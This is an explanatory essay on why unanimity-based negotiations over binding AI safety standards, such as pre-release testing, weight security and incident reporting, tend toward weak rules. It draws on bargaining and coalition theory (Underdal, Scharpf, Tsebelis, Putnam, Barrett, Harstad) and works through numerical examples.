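# Lowest-common-denominator outcomes in negotiations on binding AI safety standards

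## The argument and the negotiations it is applied to

A lowest-common-denominator outcome is an agreed rule that is no stricter than the least willing party will accept, where the rule needs that party's consent. Suppose five states are drafting a treaty on testing AI models before release, and it takes effect only if all five ratify it. Four want independent evaluators to have sixty days with each new model, but the fifth wants almost no testing and would rather have no treaty than allow more than ten days. Any treaty they agree on will give evaluators ten days or fewer.

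Scholars of international environmental agreements have argued since 1980 that negotiations requiring everyone's consent tend to produce lowest-common-denominator outcomes. Chatham House, a policy institute in London, has warned that the United Nations' consensus procedure could do the same to AI negotiations. Critics had already made this complaint about the UN's Global Digital Compact. People now use "lowest common denominator" for almost any disappointing treaty, but the original argument is narrower.

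### Underdal's law

Arild Underdal, a Norwegian political scientist, set out the argument in a 1980 book on fisheries management in the north-east Atlantic. He called it the law of the least ambitious program. Hovi and Sprinz (2006), in *The Limits of the Law of the Least Ambitious Program*, quote his central claim that "collective action will be limited to those measures acceptable to the least enthusiastic party". He limited the claim to cases where states can establish a common rule only by agreement among all the significant parties, and where they consider the rule only on its own merits.

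The argument depends on both conditions. If four of the five states can run a useful testing regime without the fifth, the fifth state's ten-day limit does not bind them. If the four offer the fifth state access to advanced chips in return for thirty days of testing, it might accept, even though it would not agree to more than ten days without the chips.

The law rests on three assumptions about how states decide. The first is that most international decisions are negotiated agreements, which usually need the consent of every state to which they will apply. Unanimity requires every party to assent, whereas consensus requires only that no party formally objects. The World Trade Organization (WTO) works by consensus. Under its founding treaty, which Van den Bossche quotes in *In Search of Consensus on WTO Consensus Decision Making*, a decision stands if no member present at the meeting formally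 objects. Silence therefore counts as consent, which makes agreement somewhat easier, but a determined objector can still block a decision, as under unanimity. In February 2025 a handful of the WTO's 166 members blocked a request by 66 others to add an agreement on electronic commerce to the WTO's rules. The assumption also fits environmental treaties fairly well. Hovi and Sprinz reproduce figures from a database of environmental regimes in which unanimity or consensus made up 79 per cent of the decision rules that states used in practice, though only 47 per cent of those written into the treaties.

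Underdal's second assumption is that states choose their bargaining positions by comparing the consequences they expect from each option. One option is always the default outcome, which is what happens if the parties do not agree. In Underdal's account, each state then acts alone. A state's limit is the point at which a stricter rule would be worse for it than that default, so the limit can move even when nobody offers the state anything. For example, a serious accident with an untested model might persuade the fifth state that having no treaty is more dangerous than it had thought, and it might then accept thirty days. Chatham House similarly suggests that substantive AI governance may come only in a crisis, once inaction is clearly more politically damaging than coordination.

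The third assumption is that each state cares only about its own payoff, not about what others receive. This rules out both generosity and a concern with relative gains, meaning how a state fares against a rival. A state concerned with relative gains might reject a testing rule that would make it safer because the rule would help its rival more, or accept a rule that would hurt it because the rule would hurt its rival more. According to Hovi and Sprinz, Underdal offered all three assumptions as useful simplifications and did not claim that they were true of states. The third looks the most doubtful for rivals in AI.

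A line of notation makes the logic plain. Let *s* be the strictness of a proposed rule, and let *L* be the strictest rule that a given party prefers to the default outcome. Each party has its own *L*. If all must consent, *s* cannot exceed any party's *L*, and so

*s* ≤ the smallest *L* among the parties.

Underdal's sentence sets an upper limit on the result but doesn't predict it exactly. If the fifth state prefers two days of testing but would accept ten, any figure from two to ten is consistent with the sentence. There may also be a minimum that the other states will accept. If the four keener states think a ten-day test would only give the public false assurance, they may prefer no treaty, and the talks will then fail. Hovi and Sprinz mostly use a stronger reading of the law, in which the least willing party's preferred program wins. They find four limits to it, which formal models of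 bargaining help to explain.

Underdal accepted that arguments, payments and political pressure sometimes change reluctant states' positions. But he held that international decision-making favours whoever opposes new collective action, because the burden of proof falls on the states that want it.

In 1998 he narrowed the claim. Only pivotal parties, those indispensable to an agreement, hold a veto in practice; any other state can refuse to join but cannot stop the rest from going ahead. Size alone does not make a state pivotal. Hovi and Sprinz point to the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty, which entered into force although the United States had repudiated it. But a treaty can take effect and still be ineffective, so a party is pivotal if an agreement either cannot take effect or would not work without it. Forty states with no frontier developers (the firms or state projects that train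 the most capable general-purpose AI models) could bring a treaty on pre-release testing into force among themselves without changing how the most capable models reach the public. The states that host the leading frontier developers are therefore likely to be pivotal whatever the ratification clause requires.

The word "ambitious" also needs defining. It can mean far from the status quo, in which case repealing half of an existing safety rule is as ambitious as extending the rule by half. Or it can mean more cooperative, in which case a proposal is more ambitious, other things being equal, if it includes more parties, covers more issues, regulates more strictly or gives more authority to a common body. In this second sense, extending the rule is more ambitious than leaving it unchanged, which is more ambitious than repealing half of it. Hovi and Sprinz use the second meaning, and "ambitious"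 has that meaning from here on.

Real proposals can be hard to rank. A strict testing rule among three states differs from a mild one among sixty in what are usually called depth and participation. Depth is how far an agreement changes behaviour from what it would otherwise have been, and participation is how many of the relevant parties join. Increasing one often reduces the other.

### Vetoes that protect a strict rule

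Two other theories, which writers sometimes equate with Underdal's law, also start from the fact that one party can block a decision. Unlike that law, they predict that the existing arrangement will survive, whether it is weak or strong.

The first comes from the German political scientist Fritz Scharpf. Scharpf (1988), in *The Joint-Decision Trap*, wanted to explain why West German federalism and the European Community held on to policies that had disappointed nearly everyone. He traced the trouble to two features that the systems shared: central decisions depended directly on the agreement of the member governments, and that agreement had to be unanimous or nearly so. His main European case was the Common Agricultural Policy, which kept food prices far above world levels. Europeans paid for it twice, once in the shops and again through the subsidies needed to buy up, store and dispose of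 the surplus. West Germany was a large net contributor and had badly underestimated how the surpluses would grow, but by the time its government understood this, the unanimity rule made the policy very hard to undo. (It had also pressed for the high prices in the first place, to protect its own farmers.)

The mechanism depends on what happens when governments fail to agree. While they are still founding a joint system, each remains free to act alone, so a government with no interest in joining stays out unless the others compensate it for joining. Once the system is running and members cannot realistically leave, failure to agree leaves the existing common policy in force, and a single government that still likes the policy can block changes to it. As circumstances change, the policy fits them less and less well, and nobody can repair it. Scharpf also warned that where members have given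 up the right to act separately, a problem goes unattended if they cannot agree on a common solution. He thought governments could avoid the trap by appealing to common values and treating the talks as joint problem-solving, rather than simply bargaining over their separate interests, but bargaining had prevailed in both of his cases.

The political scientist George Tsebelis reached a similar result by comparing national political systems. *Veto Players* (Tsebelis 2002) defines a veto player as an individual or collective actor whose agreement is necessary to change the status quo. The outcomes that all veto players prefer to the status quo make up the "winset" of the status quo. When the winset is small, large changes are impossible, and it tends to shrink as the number of veto players grows or their preferences move apart. Tsebelis argues that divided power therefore preserves whatever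 budget deficits a country is used to, high in Italy and low in Switzerland, whereas many economists had argued that divided power leads to deficits.

The five states might ratify the ten-day rule and keep it in force until all five agree to change it. If one of them proposes cutting the period to two days a year later, any of the other four can refuse, and the period stays at ten days. If four of them instead propose sixty days because new models are more dangerous, the fifth can refuse, and the period again stays at ten days. Scharpf's and Tsebelis's theories fit both results. Underdal's law, on the stronger reading, fits only the second, because in the first case the weakest proposal is rejected.

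Hovi and Sprinz trace the difference to the starting point. Underdal was writing about states that negotiate a common rule where none exists. In that situation the status quo and the least ambitious option are usually the same, so the outcome favours the reluctant party under all three theories. The theories give different results only when a common rule is already in force and stays in force if talks fail. A weak first standard for AI would be difficult to strengthen, which could be a serious fault because testing methods become outdated quickly, but one reluctant government could not easily get rid of it.

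### What a binding AI safety standard could require

A binding standard is a safety requirement that the parties are legally obliged to meet, unlike a voluntary pledge. Four kinds of requirement could plausibly become binding international standards.

- **Pre-release testing.** The developer or an outside evaluator would examine a model before the public can use it, for instance to see whether it helps people to build weapons or break into computer networks. The rule would have to settle who runs the tests, how long they get and which results block a release.
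- **Security of model weights.** The weights are the numbers that a model acquires in training. Someone who copies them can run the model without the developer's safeguards, so a standard could prescribe how developers store the weights, who may have access and what sort of attacker the defences must withstand.
- **Incident reporting.** A developer would have to notify a national or shared authority, within a set time, when a model causes serious harm or comes close to it.
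- **Conditions for halting training.** The parties would agree in advance on the warning signs that oblige a developer to stop training a model, and on what the developer must demonstrate before it resumes.

These requirements would burden some parties more than others. Even a reluctant government might welcome a rule to protect model weights, since they are a developer's most valuable property. A developer required to halt training could lose its lead. Checking compliance is also difficult, because inspectors may need to see things that firms and governments keep secret. Chatham House judged that China could not accept verification that gives third parties access to confidential weights and training processes. It also judged that the United States had no incentive to bind its AI industry by treaty when it could regulate at home if it chose.

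The least willing party may change from clause to clause, which makes the treaty weaker than the simple version of the argument suggests. One state might accept long tests but no foreign inspectors, while another might accept inspectors but only short tests. If each clause needs the consent of both, the treaty will contain short tests and no inspectors, making it weaker than the package either state would have signed. Underdal's law, as Hovi and Sprinz read it, does not capture this because it ranks proposals on a single scale from less to more ambitious.

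It is also unclear who the parties are. States sign treaties, but private firms build most frontier models, make the chips that run them and own the data centres. Chatham House notes that these firms are overwhelmingly in the United States and China, and have commercial reasons to resist transparency requirements, capability limits and verification. It adds that governments often lack the computing resources, expertise and legal authority to examine the firms' models themselves. What a government will accept in negotiations may therefore depend partly on what its domestic companies will accept. Firms can also negotiate common safety practices with one another. The least willing party is then a competing firm, and the result remains a pledge or a private contract until a legislature makes it law.

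### Changing the terms of consent

Negotiators can get more than the reluctant party would freely accept in a few ways, each of which removes one of Underdal's two conditions. A side payment gives a reluctant party money, technology or some other benefit in return for its consent. Under the fur seal treaty of 1911, for example, Russia and the United States paid Canada and Japan to stop their harvests completely, as Mitchell, Underdal and colleagues recount in *Intergovernmental Institutions*. Issue linkage makes agreement on one matter depend on terms in another, as a reward or a threat. Putnam describes a clear case at the Bonn economic summit of 1978, where West Germany agreed to extra fiscal stimulus and President Carter committed himself to decontrolling American oil prices. With either method, the parties no longer judge a rule only on its own merits.

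In a leader coalition, a group of willing parties adopts a stricter rule without waiting for everyone to agree, then tries to draw the others in. Whether that helps depends on who is left outside. Victor (2016), in *What the Framework Convention on Climate Change Teaches Us About Cooperation*, argues that a universal climate agreement could succeed only if it was watered down to suit the least ambitious countries. Victor also argues that the Kyoto Protocol's narrower group of supposedly more ambitious countries could not work for long, because most of the growth in emissions was coming from the countries it left out.

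## What models of unanimous bargaining predict

Three parties, A, B and C, are negotiating a common rule on testing AI models, and all three must consent. The rule's strictness is a number, with 0 meaning no rule. A's ideal is 80, B's is 50 and C's is 20. Each party's loss is the distance between the outcome and its ideal. If the talks fail, there is no rule.

| Strictness | A's loss | B's loss | C's loss | Total |
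|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no rule) | 80 | 50 | 20 | 150 |
| 20 | 60 | 30 | 0 | 90 |
| 40 | 40 | 10 | 20 | 70 |
| 50 | 30 | 0 | 30 | 60 |
| 80 | 0 | 30 | 60 | 90 |

C sets the ceiling at 40. A rule of 40 is 20 points above C's ideal, and having no rule is 20 points below it. Assuming that a party consents when it is indifferent, C will therefore accept any rule up to 40 and veto anything stricter. A and B prefer every rule up to 40 to having none. The ceiling is this high only because C dislikes excess strictness and excess weakness equally. If each point above its ideal hurt C twice as much as each point below, the ceiling would be 30.

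C's veto doesn't guarantee it the rule it wants most. If A or B can make a single take-it-or-leave-it proposal, it will propose 40 and C will accept. The result is 20 only if C makes the proposal, in which case A and B accept because 20 is better than nothing. Nobody would propose less than 20, since all three parties prefer 20 to anything weaker. If the parties take turns making offers, the result will fall somewhere from 20 to 40 and will tend to favour whoever loses less by waiting.

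The stronger reading of Underdal's law, in which the least willing party's preferred program wins, therefore describes the bottom of the range. It would be exactly right if the parties could choose only among three finished texts, at 80, 50 and 20. C would rather have no rule than 50 or 80, so only its own text, at 20, could pass.

### Payments and penalties

A and B may want to raise the rule from 40 to 50. At 50, C would be 10 worse off than with no rule, so it would refuse. But A and B would each gain 10 from the change, and C needs only 10 in compensation. If losses and money are in the same units, A and B can each pay C 5 and still gain 5. Neither would gain anything by paying the whole 10 alone, so each has a reason to wait for the other to pay.

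Payments raise the rule to 50, B's ideal, but no further. Moving it from 50 to 60 would bring A 10 points closer to its ideal but take B and C each 10 points further from theirs. A would gain 10, which is less than the 20 needed to compensate B and C.

Once the parties can pay one another, the right to propose affects who pays but no longer affects how strict the rule is. Harstad (2024), in *The Politics of Global Public Goods*, connects this to the economist Ronald Coase's argument that bargaining with payments lets parties carry out any project whose total benefits exceed its total costs. In the example, A can offer C 10 to accept a rule of 50. But a rule of 50 leaves A and B each 50 better off than no rule, so if C makes the proposal, it can demand 50 from each of them, and the least willing party could gain the most.

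A penalty of 10 on C for refusing raises the ceiling as much as a payment of 10, because C would then lose 30 by refusing, the same as it loses under a rule of 50. The payment leaves C as well off as it would be with no rule, at A and B's expense. The penalty leaves C 10 worse off than if nobody had opened talks, and A and B lose nothing as long as C gives in. But C has to believe that A and B would carry out the threat, and penalties such as trade restrictions usually hurt the countries that impose them too.

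Governments can also isolate a holdout by compensating its coalition partners. Hovi and Sprinz describe how the European Community negotiated a directive on large combustion plants under unanimity in the 1980s, with the United Kingdom as the least ambitious member. Other governments compensated the UK's partners, which left it isolated. The UK could still veto the directive, but doing so alone had become less attractive, and it eventually made concessions.

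### When a party minds its rival's gain

So far C has cared only about its own position. Suppose that it also resents A's success, and subtracts from its own gain a fraction *k* of whatever A gains. Compared with having no rule, a rule of strictness *s* gives A a gain of *s*, for any *s* up to 80. C's own gain is 40 − *s* once the rule is at or above 20. C therefore accepts only if

40 − *s* − *ks* ≥ 0, which means *s* ≤ 40/(1 + *k*).

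The ceiling is 40 when *k* is 0, as before, about 27 when *k* is one half, and 20 when *k* is 1. Underdal assumed that *k* is 0, so if the parties are rivals in this sense, the predicted ceiling is lower than his.

The ceiling drops from 20 to zero when *k* rises just above 1. C and A gain the same amount from any rule up to 20, so a party that weighs its rival's gain more heavily than its own will refuse every rule, including its own ideal. Whether the states behind competing AI developers are anywhere near that point is an empirical question.

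Rivalry also increases the payment needed to win C's consent. With *k* at 1, C will accept a rule of 50 only if it gains as much as A does. If A alone pays, it must pay 30, up from 10 without rivalry, which leaves A and C with a gain of 20 each. If B alone pays, it must pay 60, because its payment doesn't reduce A's gain.

The effect occurs only if the rival, A, benefits from the rule. If the rule hurt A, a resentful C would accept a stricter rule than its own interests justified. If C were instead an ally that counted half of A's gain as its own, *k* would be −½ and C would accept any rule up to 80.

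### Four limits to the law

The example so far assumes, as Underdal does, that everyone must consent and that there is no common rule at the start. Hovi and Sprinz find four limits to Underdal's law, mostly by changing these assumptions.

Some international bodies can make decisions over a member's objection. The UN's Economic and Social Council decides by simple majority. The International Whaling Commission needs three-quarters of the votes cast to amend its main schedule of regulations, and the Vienna Convention on the ozone layer lets its parties adopt amendments by a three-quarters vote if efforts at consensus fail.

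If any two of the three parties could bind the third, C would lose its veto. If the parties could freely amend proposals, 50 would win, because B and C would support it against anything stricter, and A and B against anything weaker. But if A made the only proposal and no one could amend it, A could get 80, since B prefers 80 to no rule. Hovi and Sprinz cite the European Community's negotiations on catalytic converters, which stalled under unanimity in the late 1980s, with a sizeable group of governments holding out over the treatment of small cars. An ambitious standard became possible after the Community moved to majority voting, although other factors also helped.

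Majority voting matters more as the number of parties grows. In one of Harstad's models, each country's benefit from a project depends partly on chance, and under unanimity without side payments, the project can go ahead only if every country benefits. If each country independently has a 90 per cent chance of benefiting, all ten members of a group will benefit about 35 per cent of the time. With fifty members, all will benefit about 0.5 per cent of the time, however valuable the project is on average.

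Sovereign states can refuse to join a body that might outvote them, however, so C may never agree to give up its veto. A and B could instead leave the negotiations and form a smaller group. Victor (2006), in *Toward Effective International Cooperation on Climate Change*, recommends overcoming Underdal's law by reducing the number of participants while keeping the most important countries.

**An existing common rule.** Suppose a rule of 40 is already in force and will stay in force if talks fail. Like the five states with their ten-day rule, the parties cannot agree on any change. The same is true of any existing rule from 20 to 80, because without payments every change would make at least one party worse off.

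Hovi and Sprinz's main example is the UN sanctions on Iraq, which the Security Council imposed after Iraq invaded Kuwait in 1990. The Council's decisions need nine votes out of fifteen and no veto from any of the five permanent members, so any one of those five could have blocked the sanctions at the start. Lifting them was subject to the same rule, so any permanent member that supported the sanctions could then keep them in place.

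Lock-in can occur without a veto. Under the Convention on International Trade in Endangered Species (CITES), governments need a two-thirds majority to ban trade in a species completely by adding it to the treaty's Appendix I. They need the same majority to remove it, so just over a third of the votes can keep a ban in place.

A weak existing rule can be worse for A and B than no rule. If a rule of 10 is in force, C is only 10 away from its ideal and will accept nothing above 30, though it would have accepted 40 with no rule in place. If the existing rule is 20, C will accept no increase. Negotiators who adopt a mild rule as a first step may therefore reduce the strictest rule C will accept next, unless experience with the first rule changes what C wants. An expiry date would help, because C would again face the prospect of no rule and would accept up to 40.

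Unanimity can protect a strict rule when a government proposes less cooperation than already exists. At the European Union's treaty conference of 1996–97, the UK led a group of governments that wanted to rein in the European Court of Justice. Their proposals included limiting governments' liability for breaking Community law to grave and manifest breaches. Treaty changes needed unanimity, and the proposals fell far short of it. Hovi and Sprinz stress that this least ambitious program failed because of the unanimity requirement. The UK could equally have blocked a treaty change that gave the Court more power.

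Unanimity can also produce the most ambitious proposal on the table. Suppose the rule in force is 90, which is stricter than A, B or C wants, and the three parties may replace it only with 80, 50 or 20. A's ideal is 80, which is closer to 90 than to 50 or 20, so A vetoes both of the lower proposals. B and C prefer 80 to 90, so A's proposal of 80 is the only one that can pass. It relaxes the old rule, but by much less than B or C hoped.

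**Voting order.** In their last example, Hovi and Sprinz consider two states that would each accept the other's proposal rather than have no rule, as A and B would if C were left out. If they vote on 80 first, B can safely reject it, knowing that A will then accept 50. If they vote on 50 first, A rejects it and B accepts 80. The proposal voted on last wins, so the order of voting determines whether unanimity produces the least or the most ambitious result.

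The result holds only if a rejected proposal cannot be reintroduced and neither state can credibly threaten to walk away. Both conditions are hard to guarantee in treaty talks, where delegations usually keep revising a draft until nobody objects. This limit is probably the least important in practice, although whoever controls the agenda can still gain something from it.

### Refusing a rule for fear of being stuck with it

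Lock-in gives reluctant parties a reason to refuse rules that they would otherwise accept. Harstad shows this in a model where two decision-makers must both agree to introduce a policy and must both agree to repeal it. The policy costs one of them 0.3 a year and the other 0.7. Both receive the same benefit, which changes from year to year and is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1.

If the policy could last only a year, the reluctant decision-maker would accept it whenever this year's benefit was above 0.7. But if the policy can continue and next year's benefit falls between 0.3 and 0.7, the reluctant decision-maker will want to repeal it, the keen one will refuse, and it will stay. There is a 40 per cent chance of this, with an average loss of 0.2 to the reluctant decision-maker, so the expected loss is 0.08. If next year matters as much as this one, the reluctant decision-maker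 will therefore accept the policy only if this year's benefit is at least 0.78.

A wider gap between the two costs makes the reluctant decision-maker harder to persuade, even if its own cost stays the same. If the policy costs the keen decision-maker only 0.1, the keen one will block repeal more often, so the reluctant one will hold out for 0.88. Harstad's two decision-makers belong to a single country, but the same reasoning applies to two states that hold vetoes over a treaty.

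Fear of lock-in can also distort the choice of policy. Harstad describes a 2019 model by Austen-Smith and colleagues in which every party would prefer a pollution tax to a quota if the policy lasted only one period. They may still choose the quota, because the party that finds controls more costly knows that the popular tax would be harder to repeal.

Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, finds a similar trade-off in a model where states first bargain over a deal and then have to keep to it. Fearon agrees with earlier theorists of cooperation that agreements are easier to sustain when states expect to deal with each other for a long time, because a state that cheats has more to lose. But a long future also makes the terms more important, which gives states a reason to bargain harder and delay. A binding standard is valuable because it lasts, but this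 also gives C a reason to hold out for a weaker one.

### Bluffing and holding out

In the example, everyone knows that C's limit is 40. Real negotiators have to guess, and C has a reason to mislead them. If C convinces A and B that its ideal is 15, they will conclude that it would refuse anything above 30. A would then propose 30 instead of 40, and 30 is 10 closer to C's true ideal. If A and B suspect a bluff and insist on 40 when C's limit really is 30, the talks will fail even though all three would have accepted 30.

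Side payments make bluffing more profitable. By pretending its ideal was 15, C could ask for 20 in compensation for a rule of 50, twice what it really needs. Harstad (2007), in *Harmonization and Side Payments in Political Cooperation*, studies two countries that each know only their own preferences. Payments and different rules for each country let a policy suit local conditions better, but they also create conflict and therefore delay. The countries sometimes do better if they rule out payments.

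A country can also make its reluctance genuine by choosing a negotiator who dislikes the rule more than its voters do. Suppose the rule is fixed at 50 and the three parties share the total gain equally. Compared with no rule, A and B each gain 50 and C loses 10, for a total of 90. Each should end up with 30, so C receives 40 in payments. If C sends a negotiator who believes that C would lose 40 under the rule, the total appears to be 60 and each share 20, so C receives 60. C's voters are 20 better off than if they had sent someone who shared their views.

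If all three countries send negotiators who each undervalue the rule by 30, the total gain appears to be zero, and even a small extra cost will block a rule that is really worth 90. In Harstad's 2024 account, payments make worthwhile projects more likely to be approved only if the countries' interests differ enough to outweigh the effect of choosing reluctant negotiators. This condition is more likely to hold when there are few countries and little uncertainty about the costs. With a very large number of countries, payments make the outcome worse.

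Public commitments can cause delay even when no player has private information. *Commitment and Conflict in Unanimity Bargaining* (Miettinen and Vanberg, 2024) models three or more players dividing a fixed sum. Before each round, every player may declare the smallest share it will accept. Each declaration has a known probability of collapsing, and otherwise binds the player for that round. A randomly chosen player then proposes a division. If too few of the others accept, the players try again later, when the sum is worth less to them.

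Under unanimity, there is always an equilibrium in which everyone makes the most aggressive demand possible and hopes that the others' declarations collapse. With three players, a deal in this equilibrium requires at least two of the three declarations to collapse. That happens in half of the rounds if each declaration has a 50 per cent chance of binding, and in about one round in ten if the chance is 80 per cent.

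Efficient bargaining is possible only if declarations are likely enough to bind. When declarations often collapse, a player with a moderate demand can do better by asking for more, because the collapse of a rival's declaration will free up money to take. The more players there are, the more reliable the declarations have to be.

Letting a deal pass with the consent of all but one player removes the delay. The proposer can leave out whoever demands most, so the players compete by demanding less. However, the players in Miettinen and Vanberg's model are only dividing money, and the group can do without any one of them. The result therefore applies better to the bargaining over C's compensation than to the choice of strictness, and it doesn't help when a state's participation is indispensable.

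### Ratification at home

A government that signs a treaty often needs domestic approval to carry it out. Putnam (1988), in *Diplomacy and domestic politics*, called this a two-level game, in which leaders negotiate both with foreign governments and with their own legislatures, agencies and interest groups. Unlike Tsebelis's, Putnam's "win-set" belongs to a single country and contains all the international agreements that would win approval there. An agreement is possible only if the countries' win-sets overlap.

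Suppose that C's government would accept 40 but its legislature would ratify nothing above 30. The ceiling falls to 30, and C's government, whose ideal is 20, benefits from its legislature's stubbornness. Putnam gives the example of the Panama Canal negotiations, in which the American secretary of state repeatedly warned the Panamanians that the treaty would have to satisfy at least 67 senators. The tactic can also prevent agreement. If A's legislature has meanwhile resolved to reject anything weaker than 35 as worthless, no standard will satisfy both legislatures, although the two governments could have settled on anything from 20 to 40.

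Putnam argues that win-sets are smaller when people at home would lose less if talks failed. He therefore expects self-sufficient countries such as the United States to sign fewer agreements and drive harder bargains. A small win-set also makes a government's promises less reliable. In the Kennedy Round of trade talks, American negotiators agreed to abolish a customs practice known as the American Selling Price, but Congress did not ratify the change. Putnam calls this involuntary defection, because the negotiators could not deliver what they had promised. Harstad notes that when negotiators can't tell what legislatures will accept, they may agree on a weaker rule to improve its chances of ratification.

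Domestic division can also help by giving a country's negotiators more room than unity would. Putnam imagines a country that can accept agreement X, agreement Y or neither. If 45 per cent of its legislators would accept only X, 45 per cent would accept only Y and 10 per cent would accept either, each agreement can win 55 per cent of the vote. If 90 per cent would accept only X, Y cannot pass.

Some people at C's domestic table may even want a rule of 50. Putnam found that the economic bargain at the 1978 Bonn summit was possible only because a powerful minority within each of the main governments already favoured what foreigners were demanding. The West German chancellor, Helmut Schmidt, acted reluctant in public but privately wanted the economic stimulus that he "let himself be pushed" into. A government's stated limit can therefore be well below what it would accept if an international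 deal helped it defeat opponents at home.

Once a country has joined an agreement, the institutions that made ratification difficult can help keep it in. Harstad shows that if several domestic actors must agree before a country abandons its commitment, compliance depends on whichever actor finds the commitment least burdensome. Other parties can then trust the country's promises more.

### Rules with several clauses

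This section has so far treated strictness as a single number, but a testing rule may also cover security, inspections and other issues. Putnam observes that the group with the strongest interest in an issue usually holds the most extreme position on it. In the American preparations for the Law of the Sea negotiations, the Defense Department cared most about sea lanes and the Interior Department about mining the seabed. If each group sets its country's position on its own issue, other countries will almost certainly reject the resulting package.

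Trading one clause for another can give a stricter result than bargaining over each separately. For example, a security clause might be worth 15 to C, leave A 5 worse off and not affect B. A would veto it on its own. But if the clause is tied to the testing rule, C will accept testing of up to 55 instead of 40. A package with testing at 50 would leave A 5 better off than testing at 40 without the clause, and no party would have to pay another.

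The security clause rewards C only because C could not have had it otherwise. If A had been willing to accept the clause on its own, making it conditional on stricter testing would have taken away something C expected to get. C would then see the link as a penalty and have more reason to resent it.

The parties also don't all have to adopt the same strictness. *A Theory of Pledge-and-Review Bargaining* (Harstad, 2022), which draws on the negotiations that led to the Paris climate agreement, models a process in which each party proposes only its own contribution and all must then approve the whole set. C's reluctance to do more itself would no longer limit A's pledge to 40. But C could still reject the package if it thought the others' pledges, or its own, left it worse off than no agreement.

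## What models of joining and staying out predict

A and B can avoid C's veto by making their own agreement. They can then settle on any rule from 50 to 80, whereas needing C's consent limited all three to 40. But C then follows no rule. If A's and B's restraint also makes C safer, C is free riding, which means it benefits without accepting any limits itself. B may decide it would rather be in C's position and leave, which would end the agreement.

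The economist Scott Barrett built the best-known model of this problem in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (1994). The model starts from the fact that no third party can enforce a treaty between states, so a treaty can last only if it is self-enforcing, meaning that no member would do better by leaving and no outsider would do better by joining.

### Ten states with the same interests

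Boucher and Bramoullé (2010), in *Providing Global Public Goods under Uncertainty*, set out a simple version of Barrett's model that is easy to work through with numbers. Suppose each of ten states can either hold back from some dangerous kind of AI development or not. A state that holds back loses 3.5, and each of the ten, itself included, gains 1. No state will hold back alone, since it would lose 3.5 to gain 1. The states first decide whether to join a treaty. The members then do whatever is best for them as a group, and the outsiders do not hold back.

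| Members | Gain to each member | Gain to each outsider | Total gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 or fewer | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 4 | 26 |
| 5 | 1.5 | 5 | 32.5 |
| 9 | 5.5 | 9 | 58.5 |
| 10 | 6.5 | – | 65 |

If three members acted, each would lose 3.5 and gain 3, so they do nothing. Four is the smallest group that gains by acting, and the only stable one. If one of the four leaves, the other three stop acting and the leaver loses its 0.5. A fifth state would get 1.5 by joining, but it already gets 4 outside. An agreement among all ten would give each state 6.5, but any one could leave and get 9, because the other nine would keep acting.

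The ten states in this example are equally reluctant and none has a veto, yet their treaty secures a total gain of only 26 out of a possible 65. A disappointing agreement therefore does not by itself show that a reluctant party held the others back. Full membership does not rule out free riding either. Barrett, in *International Cooperation and the International Commons*, points out that states can all join a treaty and all do too little under it, because they could not have enforced anything stricter.

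The size of the stable group depends on the ratio of what a state gives up through restraint to what that restraint is worth to one state. Boucher and Bramoullé show that the number of members must be at least this ratio and at most one more, which here means between 3.5 and 4.5. If each state gave up 1.5, only two would join, and the treaty would secure a gain of 17 out of a possible 85. If each gave up 8.5, nine would join and secure 13.5 out of a possible 15. Barrett calls it a depressing result that cooperation is often hardest to achieve when there is most to gain from it.

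The ten states could write into the treaty that it takes effect only if all of them join, so that each would seem to face a choice between 6.5 and nothing. A state that refused would still have good reason to expect the other nine to go ahead without it, because they could get 5.5 each by doing so. If the states did not all want the same thing, the clause would also restore the least willing party's veto.

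Long relationships help less than one might expect, for a similar reason. In theory, states that care enough about the future can sustain full cooperation by threatening to stop cooperating for good if anyone defects. Barrett objects that states can renegotiate. Carrying out the threat after one defection would lose the other nine 5.5 each in every later round, so they would probably agree to carry on without the defector. He argues that there may be no self-enforcing treaty that secures full cooperation among three or more parties.

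### When more restraint costs more

A state can usually choose how far to restrain itself, and each further step tends to bring a larger loss than the last. Suppose that a state taking on *x* units of restraint, beyond what it would do alone, loses *x*²/2 and every other state gains *x*. A group that maximises its members' combined gain will ask each member for one unit of restraint for each of the other members. Each member therefore takes on one unit in a group of two, two units in a group of three, and nine in a group of ten.

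The treaty now becomes stricter as it grows, and leaving becomes more attractive. A member of a group of three gains 2. If it left, the remaining two would do one unit each and it would still gain 2, so it is just willing to stay. A member of a group of four gains 4.5 but would gain 6 by leaving. Harstad's *On International Cooperation* (2024) shows that with costs and benefits of this kind, no more than three states will join, however many there are and however large the benefits.

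In a worked example from the FAO, the UN's food and agriculture agency, a stable agreement achieves little. Ten countries acting separately have combined net benefits of 38,000. A stable agreement among three of them raises the total to 57,200, but full cooperation would bring 200,000. Under other assumptions about costs and benefits, a stable agreement can have anywhere from no members to every country. In one version, many countries sign only when cooperation would add little.

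Real treaties often have far more than three members, so the model is clearly incomplete. Treaties may include penalties or rewards that the model leaves out, or require less of their members than it assumes. The model also treats each state's restraint as equally useful, which would be wrong if the least safe developer determined how much harm occurred.

Uncertainty about the danger can reduce membership further. Boucher and Bramoullé assume that states dislike risk and do not know exactly how much restraint is worth. If outsiders continue a harmful activity, members face a risk that they cannot remove. A group of any given size then tends to do more to protect itself, so fewer members are needed before action becomes worthwhile, and the stable group tends to shrink. When states instead contribute to something beneficial, such as joint research, each member tends to do less and membership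 tends to rise. An agreement to hold back dangerous AI development looks more like the first case. If so, better evidence about the danger before negotiations begin might lead more states to join.

### Making it costly to stay out

In the first ten-state example, a state that leaves the full agreement raises its payoff from 6.5 to 9, a gain of 2.5. A penalty of 2.5 on outsiders removes that gain, so full participation becomes stable if indifferent states stay in. If four states had already formed a treaty and then introduced the penalty, the other six would have the same reason to join. They would end up with 6.5 each, more than the 4 they got as free riders.

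The same penalty would deter cheating. A member that signs and then ignores the treaty saves 3.5 and loses its own unit of benefit, so it also gains 2.5. Barrett argues more generally that a treaty that can deter states from staying out can also deter them from breaking its rules, because the worst a member can plausibly do is behave like an outsider. But the penalty can deter cheating only if other members detect it, and with an AI testing rule, it may be much easier to see who has not signed than who has signed and cheated.

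The size of the penalty also depends on how many members there are to impose it. Suppose each member can impose a penalty of 0.5 on each outsider, for instance by restricting trade. Four members can then impose only 2. A fifth state would still get 2 by staying out and 1.5 by joining, so it would stay out. Six members can impose 3, which is enough to bring in a seventh, and each new member makes the penalty larger for those still outside. Whether the group stops at four or grows to ten therefore depends on reaching six members. A few states with large markets, or with control of something the others need, could get the group to that point more easily than a larger number of small states.

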